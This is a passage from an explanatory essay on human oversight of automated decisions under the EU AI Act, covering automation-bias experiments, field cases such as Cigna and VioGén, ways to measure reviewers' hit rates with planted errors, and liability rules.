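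This comparison shows how much worse the doctors did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better without AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured that directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer questions alone, then see a language model's answer with its sources, then keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

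The most important cases for oversight are those in which the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. There were 48 of these, and the doctors kept their correct answer in 31. They gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the cases with convincing sources may simply have been harder. Still, checking the sources is what a careful overseer should do, and in these cases it didn't help.

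Experience partly protects overseers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experienced specialists also have less to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit.

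### Older experiments and their successors

Psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found the same pattern in a simulated cockpit in 1999. Students tracked a target and watched a set of gauges, and some of them also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event that the gauges showed, students who had the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew that the gauges were reliable. Researchers call the first mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Skitka and colleagues thought that automated cues made people less likely to look for other information. *Black Box Warning* quotes this explanation in its discussion of AI in infectious disease medicine.

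Almost all experiments on AI advice test for commission errors, by showing people a recommendation and measuring whether they follow it. Omission errors matter just as much to the lender, because the clerk can't disagree with its software when it discards a valid application before she sees it.

In 2023 Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to look for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made with AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites this as a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. The percentage is misleading on its own, because the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. Their mistakes fell from about 13 in every 100 scans to fewer than four, and automation bias caused fewer than two of those. A hospital would accept that result, although the patients harmed by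 the AI may not be the same ones it helps.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone. But they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. The loss was concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI to begin with. This fits the idea that an overseer needs to be good at the task, since someone who can't judge a loan application unaided has little basis for rejecting an AI's recommendation.

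Later medical studies have mostly repeated both results. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites newer meta-analyses in which clinicians with AI beat clinicians alone on several kinds of diagnosis, though the effects varied widely and some of the underlying studies had a high risk of bias.

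As models improve, the average result becomes a weaker argument for human review. If a model is right more often than a human overseer, a lender that cares only about accuracy will be tempted to stop using one. Lawmakers have other reasons to require human review, such as giving applicants someone who can hear their side, but they can't assume that it will make decisions more accurate.

### What happens in daily work

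The strongest evidence that AI and people can work well together comes from MASAI, a breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the radiologists could see what the software had marked.

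Screening in the AI group took 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the comparison group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial also counted cancers that came to light between screenings, to check what both the software and the radiologists had missed. Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. There was therefore no sign that reducing the radiologists' work led to more missed cancers.

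MASAI measured how well the whole arrangement worked, not how often radiologists rejected a bad score. Its success probably depended heavily on how the work was divided. A specialist still looked at every image, and time was saved by skipping second readings for the women at lowest risk. The lender could copy part of this by sending borderline files to two clerks. Copying the follow-up would be harder, because a missed cancer eventually becomes apparent, while a lender rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

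Other evidence from real practice is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence that doctors weren't copying its assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

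That rate is lower than in most of the experiments with planted errors, but the experiments don't necessarily exaggerate the problem. Experimenters usually make 30% to 50% of the advice wrong because they need enough errors to count. Participants may catch more errors than they would at work because so many mistakes make them suspicious, or because they try harder when they know researchers are watching. They may also catch fewer, because nobody gets hurt in a written case, they can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and researchers choose plausible errors. No one knows the net effect of these differences.

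Experiments are good at showing whether a particular change, such as adding sources or removing an explanation, makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice. They can't show what share of the lender's 200 monthly errors a clerk will catch in her second year on the job. Field data could show that, but companies seldom share them. HCAMag quotes Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the University of Washington experiment, as saying that getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible".

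### Why reviewers miss errors

Rare errors are harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment on simulated baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The lender's model is wrong on 2% of files, so the clerk will usually see dozens of correct recommendations between mistakes.

Rare errors also make it risky to overrule the model. Suppose the clerk catches half of the model's 200 mistakes but wrongly overrules 1% of its 9,800 correct recommendations. She would remove 100 errors and add 98. If she wrongly overruled 2%, she would add 196, and the lender's decisions would be less accurate than if nobody had reviewed them. The risk grows as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overrule.

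There is less evidence than one might expect that lack of time makes overseers miss errors. In 2024 Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7% of cases, experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after receiving wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts judged one image at a time, whereas the clerk cannot even open the documents in a loan file in 58 seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. A deadline too short to allow checking would have much the same effect.

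*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that hospitals want AI to analyse bone marrow because specialists are scarce and overworked, but those are also the conditions in which automation bias is most dangerous. The lender likewise bought its model so it could employ one clerk instead of ten.

Disagreeing with the model can also be risky for the reviewer. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. If the clerk approves someone against the model's advice and the loan goes bad, she can be held responsible, but nobody is likely to find out if she follows the model and refuses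 a good customer.

### Explanations that persuade

Many designers hope explanations will help people see when a model is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| What the radiologist saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed advice when both diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
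|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with brief reasons | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranked list did badly, even though doctors are taught to weigh several possible diagnoses against each other in the same way. It may have looked more thorough than it was. Step-by-step reasoning did best, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned that way. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The reasoning may therefore have helped mostly by making the advice more accurate, and less by helping radiologists judge it.

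A study in *Nature Medicine* suggests that AI explanations affect doctors and lay people differently. In the study, described in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), lay people and primary care doctors used AI to help diagnose skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a written explanation, which often made them more confident in the wrong answer. The doctors were better at resisting the AI's errors. Explanations made them no more accurate than the answer alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

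An explanation might help the lender's clerk notice that the model has handled an irregular income incorrectly if she has assessed loans by hand for years, but it might just give her a reason to agree if she has only ever approved scores.

### Whether overseers lose their skills

A reviewer who can judge a case unaided today may lose that ability within a few years if the machine does most of the work. Until recently, the evidence for this in medicine was largely speculative. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot polyps during bowel examinations. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

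In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but this could be due to chance. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without AI, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

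A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first, so they had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill by using it.

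The two studies, both co-authored by Yuichi Mori, measured different things, and some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. Still, the Norwegian results suggest that a fall as steep as the Polish one is unlikely to be general. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, that also found evidence against a loss of skill.

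All of these doctors still did the whole examination themselves, with AI adding a marker on the screen. The lender's clerk no longer assesses applicants, and her successor may never have assessed one, so the lender can't take reassurance from the colonoscopy results.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to teach overseers about automation bias. In a second cockpit experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that this training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Adding a second person made no difference to either. The pairs in the experiment worked together, so the finding supports the AI Act's requirement that two people separately confirm a face match.

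The same researchers found that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for other things, such as speed, didn't help. This suggests that a lender wouldn't get its clerk to catch more mistakes by judging her on how many files she clears.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, though participants liked them least. They are not a complete solution, since the doctors in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues all committed to an answer first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations.

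Software can also warn the reviewer about doubtful advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Some of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one worked. The traffic light can also miss errors that all the models make, and reviewers who learn to trust a green light may defer to it too.

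Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the AI's answer on the kinds of scan where it was most likely to mislead. They estimated from data they already had that this would cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not test the approach on new clinicians.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, instead of the AI advising the person. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. They simulated this method with ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

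The gain came mostly from using good advice that people would otherwise have ignored. People accepted correct advice that contradicted their own view only 34% of the time, while the independent tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the new method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because people often misjudge the cases that an AI gets wrong. The new method therefore improves decisions on average but is worse than ordinary advice for catching the AI's mistakes, which is the job Article 14 gives overseers.

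Whether it would help the lender depends on how accurate its clerks are. Suppose each clerk, given ten minutes and the whole file, is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Then 38 of the model's 200 errors would remain, but the clerks would also outvote the model on 98 files where it was right, so the total would be 136 errors a month. This would take about 12 full-time clerks instead of one. If the clerks were right 80% of the time, the lender would make 464 errors a month, more than twice as many as the model makes alone.

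## Testing whether oversight is real

Controlled experiments show what reviewers tend to do, but an inspector who visits the lender has to find out what this particular clerk does. A legal demand for "meaningful" involvement doesn't tell the inspector what to count. There are five obvious candidates:

| Measure | How an inspector gets it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject | Decision logs | Whether the overrides were right |
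| Time per case | Logs, or staff hours divided by files | Whether the reviewer was reading |
| Share of errors caught | Files with known errors | How many correct recommendations the reviewer also rejected |
| Wrongful overrides | A second look at every override | Errors that the reviewer let through |
| Time needed to stop the system | A drill | Whether anyone would notice that it needs stopping |

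The first two come from records that many organisations already keep, which is probably why the best-known field figures are of these kinds. Even these figures are scarce, and Wilson and colleagues list how often people override AI at work as something researchers still need to survey.

### Job centres, police and an insurer

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, the software scored each piece of information about a person from 0 to 8 and calculated the profile from the total. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which offered the least help. Clerks could change a profile, but the Polish digital rights foundation Panoptykon reported that they did so in only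 0.58% of cases.

That rate of intervention would be fine if the profiles were nearly always right, but the job centres didn't think they were. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Panoptykon suggested that clerks rarely intervened because they lacked time, feared their supervisors or assumed that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019 for a different reason, a 2018 Constitutional Court ruling that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use.

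Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, found that officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the 95% includes any cases where they thought it was too high. In January 2025 the Interior Ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the lowest level, "no appreciable risk". The audit covered the old system, and officers may behave differently with the new one.

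In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. The doctors also received monthly scorecards showing how many claims they had handled.

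Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information. On its website, Cigna says the process only matches codes, without using AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and pays 94% of the claims automatically. If so, the 1.2-second figure applies to the remaining 6%, the only claims a doctor was supposed to look at.

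No court has yet decided who is right. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and the judge rejected the argument that an algorithm could decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm when they spent 1.2 seconds on each request. At this stage of a case, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses. They proposed March 2027 as the date to finish their written arguments on whether the case can be a class action.

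### What staff hours can reveal

Review time is more useful for disproving oversight than for proving it. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a file that stays open for ten minutes may mean only that the reviewer was away from the desk. An average can also hide a sensible division of effort. If the lender's clerk spent ten seconds on each of 9,000 simple files and eight minutes on each of the other 1,000, she would average 57 seconds per file, the same as if she had rushed through all of them.

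An inspector can use the payroll to work out the most time reviewers could have spent, even if the software keeps no logs. Reviewing 10,000 files a month for three minutes each takes 500 hours, which requires just over three full-time clerks working 160 hours each. If a lender claims to do this with one clerk, its figures can't all be right. At Cigna, 300,000 denials over two months would have taken 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 47 doctors over the same period.

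### Two clerks with the same override rate

Suppose the lender tests two clerks on the same 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Each clerk overrides 150, an override rate of 1.5%. The first reads the files, catches 100 of the errors and rejects 50 correct recommendations. The second chooses which 150 to override at random. Since 2% of all recommendations are wrong, she catches about three errors and rejects about 147 correct recommendations.

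The first clerk reduces the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 150, while the second increases it to 344. To distinguish them, an inspector needs the hit rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that she overrides. The first clerk has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while both of the second clerk's rates are 1.5%.

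Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen, combines the two rates into one measure of how well someone tells errors from correct outputs:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the curve lies below the middle, and z(0.5%) is about −2.6. The first clerk's d′ is therefore 0 − (−2.6), or about 2.6. The second clerk's two rates are equal, so her d′ is 0. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a detector with a d′ of 0 cannot tell signal from noise.

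Reviewers also differ in how much evidence they want before they override, which the theory calls the criterion. Two more clerks, with the same ability as the first but different criteria, show how much this matters:

| Clerk | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | Wrong decisions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 150 | 100 | 50 | 2.6 | 150 |
| Picks at random | 150 | 3 | 147 | 0 | 344 |
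| Reads the files, hesitant | 70 | 60 | 10 | 2.6 | 150 |
| Reads the files, eager | 335 | 139 | 196 | 2.6 | 257 |

The hesitant clerk ends up with as many wrong decisions as the first clerk, but most of hers are the model's own mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that in cases like this, accuracy and agreement with the AI, the usual measures in research on AI advice, don't show whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people demand.

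The best criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula that combines this with how common errors are. If a missed error and a needless override are equally bad, the clerk should override only when she thinks the model is more likely wrong than right. If a missed error is ten times as bad, she should override whenever she thinks the chance of an error is more than about one in 11. With that weighting, the eager clerk does the least damage of the four, although she overrides more than twice as often as the first clerk.

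A low override rate can therefore be right, especially when the model is good. Baum and Laux similarly point out that much of effective oversight by people on the loop consists of being ready to step in. Someone who watches carefully and doesn't intervene may look idle, but she would have stopped a bad output. An override log doesn't distinguish her from someone who is asleep.

### Planting errors

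The lender cannot calculate a hit rate from its logs, because they don't show which recommendations were wrong. It could have an expert recheck a sample, but that is slow. The first clerk accepted 9,850 recommendations, of which about 100 were wrong. An expert who rechecked 500 of these for ten minutes each would take 83 hours and find about five errors.

A faster test is to plant errors. Airports do this with X-ray machines that occasionally insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then record whether the screener reports it. The lender could take old applications on which several experienced assessors agreed, attach the wrong recommendation, mix them into the clerk's queue and intercept the results before any letter goes out. The draft European standard's section on automation-bias tests may lead some providers to run similar tests.

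If the lender plants 100 errors and the clerk catches 50, her measured hit rate is 50%, but luck affects that figure. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 40% to 60%. With the same hit rate on 25 planted errors, it would be about 30% to 70%, and on 400, about 45% to 55%. If a second clerk caught 60 out of 100, an inspector could not confidently say that she was better than the first.

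A very small test can also make d′ infinite, because a clerk who catches all five planted errors has a hit rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction, which adds a half to the number caught and one to the number planted. Her hit rate then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. The correction makes d′ possible to calculate, but five errors are still too few to judge her ability with much confidence.

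The interval also doesn't reflect how realistic the planted errors are. If the lender plants only obvious ones, such as an income with an extra zero, the clerk will catch a larger share of them than of the model's real mistakes. Planting 100 errors in one month would also raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to 3%, which would make errors easier to spot. Spreading them over ten months would reduce this distortion but delay the result.

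When the result is bad, the inspector has to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether the overseer can detect them. If the clerk misses an irregular income because her screen shows only a score, training her will not help. The lender could repeat the test with the full file and no time limit. If her hit rate rose from 50% to 80%, the main problem would be her working conditions. If it didn't change, she might not know enough about lending.

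False alarms are easier to check because overrides are rare. An expert could recheck all 150 of the first clerk's overrides in 25 hours and find the 50 that were wrong.

### Timing a stop

An inspector could test how quickly the lender can stop its system by announcing a fictitious fault and timing how long the system keeps issuing decisions. The drill would show if the stop button is broken or if the only manager allowed to press it is away. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, writes that an override gives little assurance if people don't understand it, are discouraged from using it or can't use it in the time available.

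However, a drill that announces the fault doesn't test whether staff would notice it, which is the hardest part. The lender issues about 500 decisions each working day. If staff need two days to notice that the model has started misreading payslips and another day to get permission to stop it, 1,500 decisions will have gone out, even if the stop button works within a second. A better drill would introduce the fault unannounced into a copy of the system and measure how long staff take from that moment to stop it.

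### Which conditions an inspector can observe

Tests show how well a reviewer performs, while an inspector may also want to know whether she is in a position to perform well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risks. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

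| Condition | What it means for the clerk | What an inspector can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her intervention changes what happens to the applicant | Follow some overrides through to the letter that the applicant receives |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case, the model and her options | What her screen shows, her training and her results on planted errors |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention | Hours, breaks and whether she catches fewer errors late in a shift |
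| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risks | Very little directly; her incentives and any patterns in her overrides |

Causal power is the easiest to check. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to have an effect, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The lender's override would be one if its software recalculated every file overnight and restored the model's recommendation. An inspector could discover this in an afternoon by checking what happened to ten past overrides.

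Intentions are the hardest to test. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. He has power, knowledge and self-control, and a regulator who saw only his override rate might take him for a diligent reviewer. Comparing his overrides across groups of applicants might expose him, but a clerk who no longer cares leaves no such pattern, because her logs look the same as those of a clerk who agrees with the model.

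Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. A clerk who sees only a score and has 58 seconds is therefore probably not morally responsible for the errors she misses, because she lacks epistemic access. They caution against equating moral responsibility with legal responsibility. They leave the conditions deliberately vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of control. They also don't try to settle how much effectiveness is enough, so an inspector can use the conditions to find out what is missing, but not to decide whether a hit rate of 50% is acceptable.

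### When nobody knows the right answer

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Repayment records leave out everyone the lender refused, and a borrower who defaults after losing his job may still have been a reasonable risk. The lender can ask experienced assessors instead, but they sometimes disagree. If two assessors reach different conclusions on 5% of files, they disagree more often than the model is supposed to be wrong. The lender can avoid this problem by planting only files on which all the assessors agree, but the test then leaves out borderline cases, where human judgement should matter most.

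With VioGén, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and nobody attacks her after the police protect her, the log doesn't show whether the protection prevented an attack or the original score was correct.

Oversight of fairness is even harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the standard the tool's provider has set. The employer's overseer might reasonably do nothing because the difference is only one person. It is unclear whether the provider's standard binds her, and without an agreed right answer it is hard to show that automation bias unduly influenced her.

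### Reviewers who know about the test

A clerk who knows when an inspector is coming will read more carefully that day. Planting errors throughout the year largely solves this problem, provided she can't tell which errors are planted. If she knows any file might be a test, she has a reason to read them all, so the test may improve the oversight it measures. Sterz and colleagues note that showing people system errors in training can help them spot errors later, so the lender should also tell her which planted errors she missed. But if the lender keeps using the same kinds of error, she will get better at finding those, and her score will overstate how many other errors she catches.

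Turning a measure into a target creates worse problems. Suppose a regulator decided that an override rate of 1.5% looked too much like rubber-stamping and required at least 5%. The clerk would have to override 500 recommendations, although only 200 are wrong, so even a perfect reviewer would have to reject 300 correct ones. Hsu and colleagues' check of approval logs could create a milder version of this problem if banks knew that their classification depended on it. Even without a target, people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel needed, as Sterz and colleagues mention.

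A target for the hit rate alone would be just as easy to meet, since a clerk who rejects every recommendation catches every error. The regulator would also have to count false alarms, but that can discourage reviewers from overriding. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through for fear that they couldn't justify rejecting it. Rechecking only the clerk's 150 overrides would put the same pressure on her. If the lender also rechecked 150 of the recommendations she accepted, it would spend another 25 hours and find only one or two errors, but she would then have to be able to justify accepting recommendations as well as overriding them.

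## Who answers when an automated decision causes harm

Suppose a test shows that the lender's clerk misses half of the model's errors, and one of those errors costs an applicant the house he wanted to buy. The supplier built the model, the lender relied on it with one clerk to check it, and the clerk signed the refusal. All of them contributed, but they don't answer to the same people:

| | Duty under the AI Act | Who can impose consequences | What the applicant can claim |
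|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier (provider) | Design the system so that people can oversee it | The authority that enforces the Act | Usually little, as he has no contract with it |
| Lender (deployer) | Follow the instructions and appoint a competent overseer | The same authority, and data protection regulators | Compensation if it broke data protection or discrimination law |
| Clerk | None of her own | Her employer | Usually nothing, because employers generally pay for mistakes that staff make at work |

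The AI Act can lead to fines but gives the applicant no right to compensation, so he has to rely on other laws.

The clerk has no duties under the Act, but she may still be at risk. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is, and that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system. McClune also describes companies that dismissed experienced staff, then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. A contractor may be worse off than an employee if something goes wrong, because the rule that employers pay for their staff's mistakes often doesn't cover contractors.

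### When a deployer becomes the provider

The lender can take over the supplier's duties without meaning to. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the lender becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the supplier's high-risk model, substantially modifies that model, or gives software that wasn't high-risk a high-risk purpose, such as using a general chatbot to score loan applicants. If the lender only rebrands the model, the two companies can agree by contract that the supplier keeps the duties.

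A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the check it must complete before selling the system) and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes probably make the retailer a provider.

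It is less clear whether the retailer becomes a provider if it only retrains the software on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu. Neither change adds a function, but either could alter who gets an interview. The answer depends partly on what the vendor's original assessment covered. Customers are free to adjust settings within the range the vendor assessed, but if it assessed only the default, they risk becoming providers when they change it.

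After the switch, the original supplier is no longer the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But a supplier doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A lender that scored applicants with such a supplier's chatbot would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to meet them. In practice, the lender probably couldn't lawfully use the chatbot for this, and the supplier may intend that result.

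According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one if the modification takes a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. Few customers who adapt a large model to their own data will use nearly that much.

Article 25 depends on an identifiable party changing something, and Schnurr describes two situations in which this fails. In the first, a hospital feeds a surgical risk score from one vendor's software into a second vendor's system, which uses it to decide when to alert staff that a patient is getting worse. The first vendor makes its score more accurate for elderly patients. The second system then receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may raise fewer alarms, although nobody has substantially modified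 either product. In the second situation, an AI agent with access to a company's files starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, such as comparing job candidates. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is a poor fit for systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

### Compensation for injuries

In the EU, people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It also removes the old €500 minimum for claims, according to *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products* by the consumer organisation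 BEUC.

If hospital software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse approves it and the patient's kidneys fail, the patient must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She would struggle to do this alone, because the manufacturer has the code and the test results.

Under the directive, if a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the software obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such an injury is typical of such a defect. If the technology is still too complex for her to prove her case, she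 need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Judges had already moved in this direction. In 2015, according to Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that courts could treat a pacemaker as defective if its model had an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. A similar argument should work for software, since every copy of a version runs the same code.

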